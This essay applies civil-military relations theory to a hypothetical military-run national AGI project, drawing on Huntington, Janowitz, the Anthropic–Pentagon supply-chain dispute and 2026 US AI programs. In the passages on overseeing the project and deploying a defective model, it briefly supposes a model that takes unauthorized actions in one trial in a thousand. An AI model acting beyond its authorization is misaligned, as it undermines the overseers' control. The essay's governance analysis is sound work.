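# Civil-Military Relations Theory and a Military-Run National AGI Project

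## Civilian control and the proposals for a military AGI project

Civil-military relations theory is the branch of political science that studies how governments keep control of their own armed forces. It draws mostly on the history of armies, coups and, since 1945, nuclear weapons. It may have gained a new subject in 2024, when a former AI researcher predicted a national project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) and a commission that advises Congress recommended one. AGI here means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. The researcher and the commission both took the wartime atomic bomb program as a precedent. Such a project could end up under a defense chain of command. Officers and defense officials would then hold something that might become more powerful than any weapon now in service, and the elected government would need a way to stay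 in charge of it.

### The problem of the armed protector

An army strong enough to beat a state's enemies can also ignore or remove the state's own government. Peter Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University, named this the "civil-military problematique" in 1996. Feaver's *Right or Wrong?* (2025), which looks back on that work, describes the field's central concern as how to have a military strong enough to protect society and the state, yet sized and obedient enough not to threaten them. Keeping the army weak could remove the danger of a coup but would risk defeat in war, so most of the theory is about how to get a strong army to obey. The American founders already had this worry, according to No Left Turns' commentary *Huntington's The Soldier and the State at Fifty* (2007), which credits Samuel Huntington's 1957 book with the first systematic theory of the subject.

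To the historian Richard Kohn (1997), civilian control means that officials outside the professional armed forces make or approve every government decision about national security, in peace as well as in war. By this demanding standard, an officer who settles a question that belonged to civilians violates civilian control even if the decision is good, and a coup is only the most extreme violation. Kohn adds that democracy requires civilian control, though a country can have civilian control without democracy.

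Feaver expresses the same principle as a norm, that civilians "have the right to be wrong", and thinks it strains military professionalism. The strain could be severe in an AGI project. If an officer in charge of the laboratory believes the next step is dangerous and the president orders it anyway, the officer's role under the norm is to give advice and then comply, even though the mistake might be irreversible.

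The law professor Rosa Brooks doubts that civil-military relations theory focuses on the right threat. In *Understanding Current Threats to Democracy*, she argues that worry about civilian control presumes the military is the main institution able to subvert democracy by force, because it holds the tools of large-scale violence. Recent technology has created means of coercion outside the military. Her point applies to AI today. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), a study of how the US government might take over AGI development, reports that most of the work is now in the private sector, with minimal oversight. Someone who watched only the generals would miss a chief executive who misused the same system. The objection has less force against a project under military command, because the military would then control both the new means of coercion and the old ones.

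### What there is to control

An AGI project offers its overseers at least four things to hold on to.

The most visible form of control is over compute, the specialized chips and data centers on which developers train and run AI models. Data centers at this scale are large, expensive and use a lot of electricity, so a government can find them and cut their power. Shutting one down is a blunt measure because it stops the useful work along with the dangerous work.

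Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has the weights and enough computers can run the model. Custody of weights means physical possession of them, as distinct from the authority to order their use. It is harder to verify than custody of a warhead, because a thief can copy weights and leave the original in place.

Training decisions determine what a model learns from, which behavior its makers reward, and when a training run begins or stops. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, describes a hypothetical case in which someone must decide whether to wait in *IV. The Project*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. The staff's measurements of alignment (whether a system pursues the goals its makers intend) have become ambiguous, and a three-month delay would give the staff more confidence, but intelligence reports indicate that China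 has stolen the weights and is racing ahead.

Deployment covers who may use the finished system, for which tasks, and with what access to other systems, weapons included.

Military command developed around orders to use force or hold back, the last of these four kinds of decision. It fits the other three less well. An officer who controlled training could shape how a system responds to anyone's later orders without ever issuing an operational order. Civilian leaders who tightly controlled deployment but left training to the laboratory would fall short of Kohn's standard, perhaps without realizing it.

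### Two lines of authority in the Pentagon

American law separates the commanders who use the armed forces from the departments that build them up. For operations, under the U.S. Code's sections on *Combatant commands*, the chain of command runs from the president to the secretary of defense to the commander of a combatant command. A combatant command is a joint headquarters responsible for a region or a function, such as US Central Command or US Cyber Command. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officer, may pass orders along but has no command authority. The chain-of-command provision begins "Unless otherwise directed by the President", so a president can apparently reroute the chain without a new statute.

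The administrative line runs from the president to the secretary of defense and then to the civilian secretaries of the Army, Navy and Air Force. Their departments recruit, train and equip forces, write budgets and manage weapons purchases, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, updated in September 2026. Congress established the present division of authority in the Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986, after a failed mission in Iran in 1980 and the Marine deployment to Beirut in 1983. Some observers had blamed those failures on confusion over whether the services or the combatant commanders were in charge.

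Congress did not write these rules with an AI laboratory in mind, so where one would fit has to be inferred. On the administrative line, it would be a development program whose manager would answer to a service secretary or to the under secretary for research and engineering. The laboratory would hand its finished model to a combatant command for use. Civilians would fill every level above the program.

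In the operational chain of command, the laboratory would be a unit inside a combatant command, perhaps one that Congress created for the purpose, as it did with Cyber Command. A four-star officer would run the command, and the defense secretary would be the only civilian between that officer and the president. The U.S. Code gives such a commander wide powers, including organizing and employing forces as the commander "considers necessary" for assigned missions. The post formally requires joint service experience, which the president may waive, but no technical knowledge. Congress would also find the money harder to follow. The Congressional Research Service has identified no publicly accessible way for Congress to track combatant commands' spending directly, because that spending usually flows through the military departments.

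The division suits tanks better than it suits AI. A tank passes from builder to user before it fights, which gives civilians a natural point to check and approve it, but a model can start work as soon as its weights exist. Aschenbrenner expects the project's own AI systems to do most of the research on their successors, so the builders would be running the most capable systems in the country before anyone had formally deployed them. A laboratory on the administrative line would then have an operational capability with no combatant commander over it, which could bring back the confusion that Congress tried to end in 1986.

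### Two proposals, and the commander neither one names

Aschenbrenner's essay is mainly a forecast. He expects some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028, once officials see that AI has become a decisive military technology. He allows that researchers might become military employees, but thinks a joint venture between AI companies, cloud computing providers and the government is more likely, with a relationship like the one between the Pentagon and Boeing or Lockheed Martin. The companies would merge their efforts more or less voluntarily, Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars, and a core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site.

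He bases his argument for government control on civil-military relations. Superintelligence, by which he means AI much smarter than humans, will at first be the most powerful military weapon, and democracies decided long ago that governments should control the military. The US military could already seize power if it wanted to, but in his account it is held back by courts, laws and norms that have lasted for hundreds of years, including the norm that generals refuse illegal orders. AI companies' special governance structures, by contrast, collapsed the first time anyone tested them.

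One of his own footnotes weakens the case. He warns that a company's chief executive could use superintelligence to overthrow the government without employees' help, because AI would have replaced most of them. The same would be true of a general or a president. If AI systems do the work that officers do now, a norm that officers refuse illegal orders protects much less than it used to.

Aschenbrenner says little about who would command the project. He suggests Senate confirmation for key officials, and notes that Congress and even the vice president did not know about the Manhattan Project (an Army general directed that project's civilian scientists). He also points out that private companies may make components for nuclear weapons but may never possess a complete one, and says his own plan would be far more privatized. A company might therefore keep custody of the weights while the government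 held the authority to use them. He does not say who could overrule whom. He asks what a sane chain of command would look like, and says that almost no one has worked on the question. Some work has appeared since then, including *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), which has a section on the chain of command.

The other proposal came from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a twelve-member body that Congress created in 2000. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) is that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The Commission defines AGI more ambitiously than most, as systems that match or exceed humans in all cognitive domains and would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. Under that definition, its program would aim at something close to Aschenbrenner's superintelligence.

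The Commission made two specific requests of Congress. The first was to give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies. The second was to direct the defense secretary to give items in the AI supply chain a "DX rating", the highest priority under the system by which the government moves its orders ahead of a supplier's other business. The rating would give the Pentagon some influence over the supply of compute, and it is the only role the recommendation assigns to the Pentagon. The recommendation does not name a lead department or a commander, or say who would have custody of the model weights. When Axios (2025) asked what the project would entail, the commissioner Michael Kuiken replied that it had to work through contracts with companies, and added, "We sort of left that to the executive branch". Asked about the danger that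 humans could lose control of AGI, he acknowledged risks along the way and said that he would rather see the American government have the capability than the Chinese one. His answer does not address how the American government would control its own project.

### Where things stood in October 2026

As of early October 2026, no publicly known American program amounted to a military AGI project. Aschenbrenner's political forecasts had done worse than his technical ones. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a blogger's review, found that by May 2026 most of the technology and infrastructure forecasts it examined had come true or gained support. It also found that the companies had not merged, Congress had not appropriated trillions of dollars, and no coalition of democracies had formed. Some of his deadlines run to 2027 or 2028. Meanwhile, the government had started several smaller projects in different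 departments.

The proposal whose language most resembles that of a Manhattan Project belongs to the Energy Department, a civilian department outside the defense chain of command. In November 2025 President Donald Trump signed an order that created the Genesis Mission and called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". Banyan Hill's investment newsletter *The Manhattan Project for AI Is Finally Here* presents the order as a bid for superintelligence, but the passages it quotes are about AI-enabled science. The department is to work with national laboratories, universities and AI companies on a shared computing and data platform for research.

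The Pentagon's own program is about using AI. In a memorandum of January 9, 2026, the Department of War (2026), the administration's current name for the Defense Department, set out to become an "AI-first" fighting force through seven projects. They include drone swarm tactics, battle-planning agents, and GenAI.mil, which gives three million personnel access to commercial models. Each project has a single leader, and all seven are on the administrative line because their progress is reported monthly to the deputy secretary and the under secretary for research and engineering, both civilians.

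The memorandum does not mention AGI, although it has a classified annex. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wants the newest commercial models in service within 30 days of their public release, which leaves training decisions to the companies. He wants broad freedom in deploying the models, and ordered that contracts for AI services include the phrase "any lawful use", a demand at the center of the department's dispute with the AI company Anthropic. He also told the department to accept that moving too slowly is a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". Kohn would recognize this as civilian control because a civilian secretary made the choice, which shows that civilian control does not guarantee caution.

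The Super Intelligence Force is less military than its name suggests. Trump announced it on October 4, 2026, a few days after ordering agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), an Associated Press report, treats the name as part of that rebranding. Clayton leads the group, alongside Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Scott Kupor of the Office of Personnel Management and Emil Michael, the Pentagon under secretary who receives the monthly reports on the seven projects. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, rather than through the defense secretary. Hegseth is an ordinary member, according to the charter that Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* describes.

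Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) reports that the group's first task is to deliver, within 120 days, a study of AI's risks and opportunities and of the federal government's role in overseeing the technology. The study is therefore due around the start of February 2027. Trump gave no indication in his announcement of what authority the group would have, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* The group coordinates and advises, and nothing made public gives it a laboratory, computers or a model of its own.

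Congress has put AGI on the Pentagon's agenda more directly. Section 1535 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, required the defense secretary to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by April 1, 2026. The committee is to meet quarterly and report to Congress by January 31, 2027, according to *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws. Its members are senior Pentagon officials. In a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold describe their task as making department policy for the evaluation, governance and risk mitigation of advanced AI and AGI. An earlier Senate bill had put AGI in the committee's name and made the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs its co-chairs, according to Congress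 Docket's summary. A civilian and an officer would have led the committee jointly, with the secretary above them making the decision.

The fiscal 2027 act was still a bill in September 2026. The Congressional Research Service reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee's version would create a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command. Judging by its name, the command would use autonomous machines rather than build AGI, but it could give AI-driven forces their own commander in the operational chain of command.

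## Huntington's bargain: professional autonomy for political neutrality

Since 1957, American officers have mostly taken their idea of civilian control from Samuel Huntington, and an officer who took command of an AGI laboratory would probably bring that idea along. In *The Soldier and the State*, Huntington argued that a government gets an obedient army by leaving military matters to it. In *Paradoxes of Professionalism* (2020), the political scientist Risa Brooks (not the law professor Rosa Brooks) quotes a former commandant of the Army War College who thought that officers absorb this logic from their time as lieutenants. Huntington wrote about armies, so applying his criteria to AI developers is an inference.

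### The argument of *The Soldier and the State*

Huntington starts from two pressures on every armed force. The functional imperative comes from threats to the country's security, which the force must be able to defeat. The societal imperative comes from the dominant beliefs, groups and institutions in its society. These pressures can conflict, because an army that conforms entirely to society's values may lose its wars, and society may not tolerate an army built purely for war. Huntington thought the United States of the 1950s faced a severe form of this conflict, because a liberal country that distrusted soldiers had to keep a large standing army for decades.

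His solution depends on the character of the officer corps. He classes officership as a profession, like medicine or law, and gives a profession three marks:

- **Expertise.** Officers are specialists in the "management of violence", which means planning, organizing and directing a force. The skill takes a career to learn.
- **Responsibility.** Officers owe their skill to one client, society, and may use it only for purposes that society approves through the state.
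- **Corporateness.** Officers see themselves as a body apart from laymen. The body sets standards for entry and enforces them on its members.

Huntington's argument from these marks to political neutrality is roughly as follows. Mastering war takes up an officer's working life and gives no special competence in politics. Because this skill is dangerous unless it serves the state, officers have a duty to let the state's lawful leaders choose the ends. The officer corps teaches this duty and punishes breaches of it. Civilians, in turn, recognize a military sphere and stay out of it. Officers then do not need a political party to protect that sphere, so they have little reason to take sides.

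Classics of Strategy's *The Soldier and the State* calls this a bargain. Civilians grant the officer corps autonomy over tactics and operations, and in return the corps will serve, in Huntington's words, "any civilian group which secures legitimate authority within the state". Civilians keep control of policy and grand strategy.

Huntington called this arrangement objective control. He contrasted it with subjective control, in which one civilian group (a party, a social class, a ruler) increases its own power over the military. He objected that civilians never rule as a single body, so in practice subjective control gives one faction the army at another's expense. He also thought it made armies worse at fighting, as Owens notes in *Democracy at Arms*, a review of Huntington's work. A president who filled an AGI laboratory with personal loyalists would be practicing subjective control, and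 the laboratory might be a danger to the next president even if it obeyed this one perfectly.

### Whether AGI developers are a profession

In a military AGI project, the bargain could cover the officers in command or the researchers and engineers who build the models. The officers have all three marks of a profession, but Huntington's reason for deferring to them is that they know more than civilians about war, which doesn't justify deferring to them on how to train a neural network. The developers have the relevant knowledge, so they are the better candidates for autonomy.

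AI developers' expertise is real but immature. People can join a leading AI company without completing a common course of study or passing a licensing exam. More seriously, developers can build systems whose behavior they cannot fully predict. At a federal appeals court hearing about one such system in May 2026, Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Civilians defer to surgeons partly because surgeons can usually say what an operation will do. AI developers can offer that assurance for only some properties of a model.

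Responsibility to a single client fits developers less well. They have obligations to an employer, its investors and its customers, and often feel one to humanity at large, but none of these is the state. Many developers also hold shares in their companies, so a decision to release or delay a model can change their personal wealth, whereas officers do not have to consider how their advice will affect their own stock. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sold shares to the public at $83 in November 2026 and closed its first day of trading at $97.17. By the next morning the price had fallen almost to $83, and that day a senior Pentagon official called the company a risk on television, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The timing does not show that his remarks moved the price.

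The developers have very little corporateness. Each company writes its own rules on acceptable use, and no body can expel someone from the field. A company can fire a researcher, who may then join a competitor or start one. Dario and Daniela Amodei worked at OpenAI before they founded Anthropic in 2021, as Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* recounts. An American officer, by contrast, cannot resign and join a rival army. Still, the developers show some signs of a common identity. When Anthropic sued the Pentagon in March 2026, employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief on its side in their personal capacities, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

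A government project could supply some of what is missing by employing the developers directly, requiring them to swear an oath and sell their shares, and setting up a board that could revoke their licenses. It can already exclude people by denying them security clearances. But officials, not the profession, control clearances, so an administration that denied them to people whose politics it disliked would in effect be exercising subjective control.

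### Deploying a model with a known defect

Suppose testers find that a model obeys its operators in nearly every trial but takes an unauthorized action in one in a thousand. The commander wants the model in service this month. Under Huntington's division of responsibility, the developers measure the failure rate, look for the cause and estimate how long a repair would take. Civilian leaders decide whether the country should accept the risk, which they might do if a rival is close behind.

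Developers would settle part of the political question while answering the technical one. They choose which situations to test and decide what counts as an unauthorized action. They also need to know the intended use, because one failure in a thousand may be tolerable in a system that drafts memos but disastrous in one that conducts cyberattacks. A civilian who receives only the final failure rate therefore accepts many of the developers' judgments about acceptable risk.

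In a passage that Brooks quotes, Huntington says professional standards can justify disobedience when a statesman orders something militarily absurd on a strictly military matter with no political implications. An order to falsify the test method might meet that condition, but an order to deploy a powerful model almost never would, because deployment has obvious political implications. A developer given a deployment order would have to describe the defect plainly and then comply.

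The rule also limits the laboratory's discretion. When a commander discovers that a military decision has political consequences, Huntington expects the commander to let political leaders make it. A laboratory director who waived the defect without telling civilians would break the bargain, as would one who secretly delayed the release.

### How norms against politics can produce it

Brooks argues that Huntington's norms have three paradoxical effects. The first is that they can make officers more political. Huntington partly defines professionalism as staying out of politics, so officers who think of themselves as professionals may assume that nothing they do is political. Her main example is resignation in protest. A general who resigns can turn the public against a president's decision and so limit what the president can do. In surveys of veterans who had held high-level posts, the share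 who thought resignation was a proper response to an "unwise" order rose from 28 percent in the late 1990s to 63 percent in 2013.

The second paradox is that civilians can lose control of the military while keeping their authority over it. Officers who regard autonomy as a right come to resent oversight, and some civilians come to share that view. In his first term, President Trump let commanders decide on many raids and air strikes without asking him, and described this as letting the military do its job. The command in Afghanistan also began withholding its figures on the performance and casualties of Afghan government forces. Trump could still give any order, but outsiders had less evidence of whether the war was serving his stated goals.

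Brooks's third paradox concerns effectiveness, which she illustrates with President Obama's 2009 review of the war in Afghanistan. General Stanley McChrystal asked for 40,000 more troops. Vice President Biden preferred a narrower campaign against al-Qaeda, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs developed an option that needed only 10,000 to 20,000. The chairman, Admiral Mike Mullen, disliked it and barred it from leaving the Pentagon. McChrystal said in 2019 that he had told his staff they were "technicians" following the Huntington model. Obama sent 30,000 troops, and Brooks judges that their battlefield gains brought no lasting political benefit.

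A laboratory director could restrict a president's choices in the same way, by never writing up a slower or safer training plan. Civilians would be even less likely to notice, since few could draft the missing plan themselves.

Huntington has had critics from the start. The sociologist Morris Janowitz accepted that officers would have some political role and wanted education to prepare them for it. Feaver found that professionalism did not stop Cold War officers from working against civilian policy. Small Wars Journal's *It's Time to Ditch Huntington* (2025) blames the separation of war from politics for American failures against insurgents.

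Owens defends Huntington's book as still offering useful insights despite its flaws. A review article in Contemporary Thinkers' *Samuel Huntington* also finds the concepts useful, but calls objective control weakest on how political leaders and the most senior officers should deal with each other, which is the relationship at issue in Brooks's Afghan case. Brooks credits the norms with creating a baseline of nonpartisanship and deference to civilians.

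A defender could also object to her evidence. The surveys record opinions, and the officers who held them may never have absorbed Huntington's norms, rather than been misled by them. Huntington would have condemned the leaks and interviews that put public pressure on Obama in 2009. McChrystal's remark is harder to explain away, because he thought he was following the model at the time.

### Whether civilian leaders have kept their side

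The bargain also requires civilians to respect officers' professional autonomy and not recruit them as political allies. Trump tested the second condition early. Brooks recounts that in 2017 he spoke to troops at an Air Force base about their votes for him, and later urged service members to lobby Congress for his program.

In February 2025, early in his second term, he removed General Charles Q. Brown Jr. as chairman of the Joint Chiefs. Hegseth announced that he would also replace Admiral Lisa Franchetti, the head of the Navy, along with the Air Force's vice chief of staff and the top uniformed lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force. In April the administration dismissed General Timothy Haugh, who led both the National Security Agency and Cyber Command, and gave no public reason.

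Hegseth did give reasons for the February dismissals. He said that new leaders would return the military to its core mission of fighting and winning wars, that a president deserves to choose his own military advisers, and that he wanted lawyers who would not act as roadblocks. In a speech to generals and admirals at Quantico, Virginia, that September, he said that he could hardly change a culture while keeping the people who had created or benefited from it. By then, five former defense secretaries, including James Mattis from Trump's first term, had asked Congress for hearings and warned that the dismissals could politicize the military.

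A president may lawfully replace senior officers, and removing one who obstructs policy is compatible with objective control. For Huntington, the important question is whether the successors would serve the next administration equally well. Hegseth's stated reasons do not settle this. If each new administration replaces officers to change the culture, officers will learn that their careers depend on which party wins, which gives them a reason to take sides. That holds even if, as Hegseth would say, earlier civilian leaders had imposed their politics on the military and he was undoing it.

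Military lawyers matter particularly for AI because they are among the people who tell commanders what the law permits, and the law is the only limit under the "any lawful use" term that Hegseth wants in AI contracts.

### The Anthropic dispute, 2025–2026

Anthropic refused to accept that contract term in full. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin, gives the fullest account of what followed, based on largely undisputed facts. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used a special version, Claude Gov. The usage policy for this work allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon raised no security objection at the time. It granted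 the company a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

In fall 2025 the department and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails to Under Secretary Emil Michael that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare. He also argued that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible.

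Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors had never raised them. He said that if Anthropic still refused by 5 p.m. on February 27, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. Amodei publicly declined on February 26. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and some others. Hegseth then announced the designation and said that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic.

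The formal designation, dated March 3, used two laws. One, a defense procurement statute, concerns sabotage by an "adversary". The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, concerns similar acts by "any person". Michael said in a memorandum that Anthropic might disable or alter its model during a military operation. But on March 4 he emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

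Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9. In California, Lin blocked the measures on March 26, noting in her preliminary injunction order (2026) that the government had never applied the label to a domestic company. On August 27 she ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it due process and misused the procurement statute. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model and was basing its case on a loss of trust. Lin added that the Pentagon was free to choose another vendor.

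The appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result under the 2018 act. In April it declined to suspend the designation while a war was under way, and on September 25 it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority required only a reasonable concern about reliability, not bad intent. The judges cited Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency and evidence that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would violate its terms. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she read the act as requiring malice. The majority also found that the designation resulted from a refused contract term and was unconnected to Anthropic's advocacy, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

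Lin's account makes both examples look weaker. The refusals happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. An unnamed executive had questioned Claude's use in one military operation, but Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection.

As of November 20, 2026, Lin's injunction still blocked the broader measures, and the designation under the 2018 act remained in force. On October 13, Anthropic had asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed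 Pro-executive Panels Before*, 2026). Michael said on television that the Pentagon was not using Claude for war activities, although it had used Claude in the Iran war after the talks collapsed.

### A veto, or a refusal to sell

Hegseth argues that Anthropic tried to seize "veto power" over military operations, which belong to elected leaders and their appointees. The best evidence for this is Michael's sworn account of a meeting on December 4, 2025, in which he says Anthropic's leaders told him the department would have to call the company in real time for permission to cross one of its red lines. In combat, this would mean asking a contractor for approval. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute accepts that a company may criticize the government or decline its business. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling in Anthropic PBC* (2026), he objects to a supplier becoming essential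 to military missions while keeping control over lawful uses.

On the other reading, Anthropic was a seller that declined two uses it thought unsafe. Amodei wrote that military decisions belong to the department, and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. The limits were only written terms, since the company could not see the Pentagon's prompts or shut down a deployed model. Lin found no evidence that it had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy. Michael complained on television that Anthropic forbids "weapons development" and battlefield management, but those restrictions would be broader than the two limits Lin describes.

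Huntington's distinction between technical and political questions puts the two limits in different categories. The claim that Claude cannot reliably run autonomous weapons is a developer's technical judgment, and a government would be foolish to ignore it. The claim that surveillance law is out of date is mostly political, and in a democracy Congress should decide it. The veto reading is therefore stronger for the surveillance limit. But Huntington demanded neutrality from officers, who have accepted a duty to obey, and a company has no such duty before it signs a contract.

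Hegseth's remark about other vendors also weakens the charge of a veto, because a customer who can buy elsewhere still makes the decision. The charge was more serious while classified systems depended on Claude and had no ready replacement. Even then, the government could have ended the contract without taking further action. Anthropic argued in its October petition that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

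A single national project would leave the government without alternative suppliers. If the project's developers refused to allow a use, their refusal would be the kind of veto that Hegseth described, and the government would have a much stronger case for compelling them. Individual developers could still resign, but Brooks's warning about generals would apply to them too. A resignation that turns the public against a president's decision has political effects even if the person resigning considers it a purely technical protest.

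## Janowitz: control through ties to civilian society

Morris Janowitz argued in *The Professional Soldier* (1960, reissued in 1971) that officers would be more reliable if they belonged to civilian society, whereas Huntington wanted them to live somewhat apart from it. An officer who grew up among civilians, studied with them and works beside them will share most of their values, and so has less reason to defy the leaders they elect. An AGI project would start with an advantage here, because nearly everyone able to build AGI today is a civilian. It could lose that advantage if secrecy cut its staff off from the rest of civilian society.

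### Heroic leaders, managers and technologists

Janowitz described three types of officer. The heroic leader is the traditional warrior, who leads by courage and example. The manager treats war as a problem of planning and organization. The technologist is a specialist in a field such as weapons or communications. According to an essay from the Australian Army Research Centre, these types do not correspond to official American categories of officer.

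Janowitz thought technology favored the manager because it made military work more like civilian work. He gives his reasons in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military Mission* (1960), an extract from one of his earlier studies. Complex weapons need technicians with civilian skills. Deterring war, rather than fighting it, draws officers into politics and economics. Political leaders need officers to explain what new weapons mean for strategy, which mixes political and military roles.

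Janowitz thought this convergence had limits. Soldiers must keep fighting after the first exchange of fire, and a threat deters only if the force behind it is ready to fight. Officers therefore respect civilian engineers but don't model themselves on them. They admire commanders who act from patriotism rather than for money.

These limits come from combat. An AGI laboratory's staff would not fight, so convergence could go further there than Janowitz expected. The staff would use the same skills and tools they had used at a company, and they would be more independent than most officers because they could leave for similar civilian work.

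However, shared skills do not guarantee a shared culture. In the War on the Rocks article *Technology and Future War Will Test U.S. Civil-Military Relations*, Risa Brooks writes that military subordinates seldom challenge their superiors, while technology workers expect to challenge theirs. She warns that some officers might mobilize politically if civilian experts took over work the military considers its own.

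Janowitz's ideal was a "constabulary" force, by which he meant a military that is always ready to act, uses as little force as possible, and seeks workable international relations instead of victory. He contrasted "absolutist" officers, who see war as the basis of international relations and total victory as its goal, with "pragmatists", who see war as one tool alongside economic and ideological ones. If an American project were ahead of China's, an absolutist commander would probably want to extend the lead until China could not catch up. A pragmatist might advise the president to trade part of the lead for an agreement.

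### The disagreement with Huntington

Huntington and Janowitz both accepted that the Cold War required a large standing force, and both wanted officers to be good at fighting. They disagreed about how much politics an officer should understand. In the Clements Center's *Panel Remarks* (2020), Suzanne Nielsen, who teaches at West Point, objects that Huntington's division between soldier and statesman leaves nobody to do strategy, the work of connecting military means to political goals. Janowitz wanted officers to study political and military affairs together from the academy onward.

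Huntington and Janowitz also disagreed about why officers obey. Huntington relied on their professional ethic. Janowitz thought law, tradition and professional standards mattered, but also wanted officers to share the values of the society they served. *The Continuing Relevance of Morris Janowitz's The Professional Soldier* (Nielsen and Liebert, 2021) says Janowitz's approach has been the more influential among sociologists.

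A follower of Huntington could reply that officers who share civilians' values will also take sides in their disputes. In a divided country, officers' close ties may be to only one side of society.

Janowitz also saw reliance on large numbers of draftees as a powerful civilian influence on the military, but the United States ended the draft in 1973. In Australia, professional soldiers have arguably grown further from society since the Vietnam War, according to another essay from the Australian Army Research Centre. This suggests that adopting civilian skills does not always keep an army close to civilian society.

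### Recruitment, education and contact in an AGI project

Janowitz found that American officers were coming from a wider range of social backgrounds than before, which made the officer corps less of a caste. An AGI project would have trouble matching this because its first few hundred researchers would come from a handful of companies and universities, and would resemble the AI industry more than the country as a whole.

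Security rules would narrow the group again, because the government normally grants clearances only to citizens. The think tank MacroPolo used papers from a leading 2022 conference to identify top AI researchers working in the United States, and found that 38 percent had earned their first degree in China and 37 percent in the United States. The count is four years old, and some of those researchers have probably become citizens, but a citizenship rule could still exclude many of the field's best researchers.

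That exclusion has mixed effects on social control. A foreign government can pressure a researcher through relatives in that country, so the rule removes a real danger. But foreign-born researchers also have American neighbors, spouses and colleagues. Excluding these researchers would make the staff more uniform and leave it with fewer friends in the wider field, where people might notice that something had gone wrong.

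Both officers and researchers would need education. Officers would need to learn enough about AI to follow an argument over a training run, and researchers would need to learn who may lawfully give them orders and what to do about an unlawful order. Janowitz imagined this education lasting a whole career, but a rushed project might offer only a two-week course.

Secrecy damages everyday contact more than any other tie to civilian society. A researcher at a secure site can still go home, attend church and argue about politics, and those habits may keep her values close to her neighbors'. But she cannot tell them what she is building, so she won't find out if it alarms them. If the project also moved families onto a closed site, she would lose the ordinary contact too.

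### Detachment 201

The US Army has tried bringing civilian technologists into its ranks on a small scale. On June 13, 2025, it commissioned four of them as lieutenant colonels in a new Army Reserve unit, Detachment 201:

- Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the data company Palantir
- Andrew Bosworth, chief technology officer of Meta
- Kevin Weil, then chief product officer of OpenAI
- Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer and an adviser to the AI company Thinking Machines Lab

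The four became part-time senior advisers and could keep their jobs, according to the U.S. Army's *Army Launches Detachment 201* (2025). None had a military background. An Army spokesman first said they would serve one weekend a month and two weeks a year, but The Next Web's *More Big Tech executives just became Army officers* later put the minimum at 112 hours a year, with remote work allowed. The Army did not hold an open competition for the first places. Sankar helped recruit the other three, according to a Wired report quoted in Defense One's *The Army's not sure what its new 'Executive Innovation Corps' will actually do* (2025).

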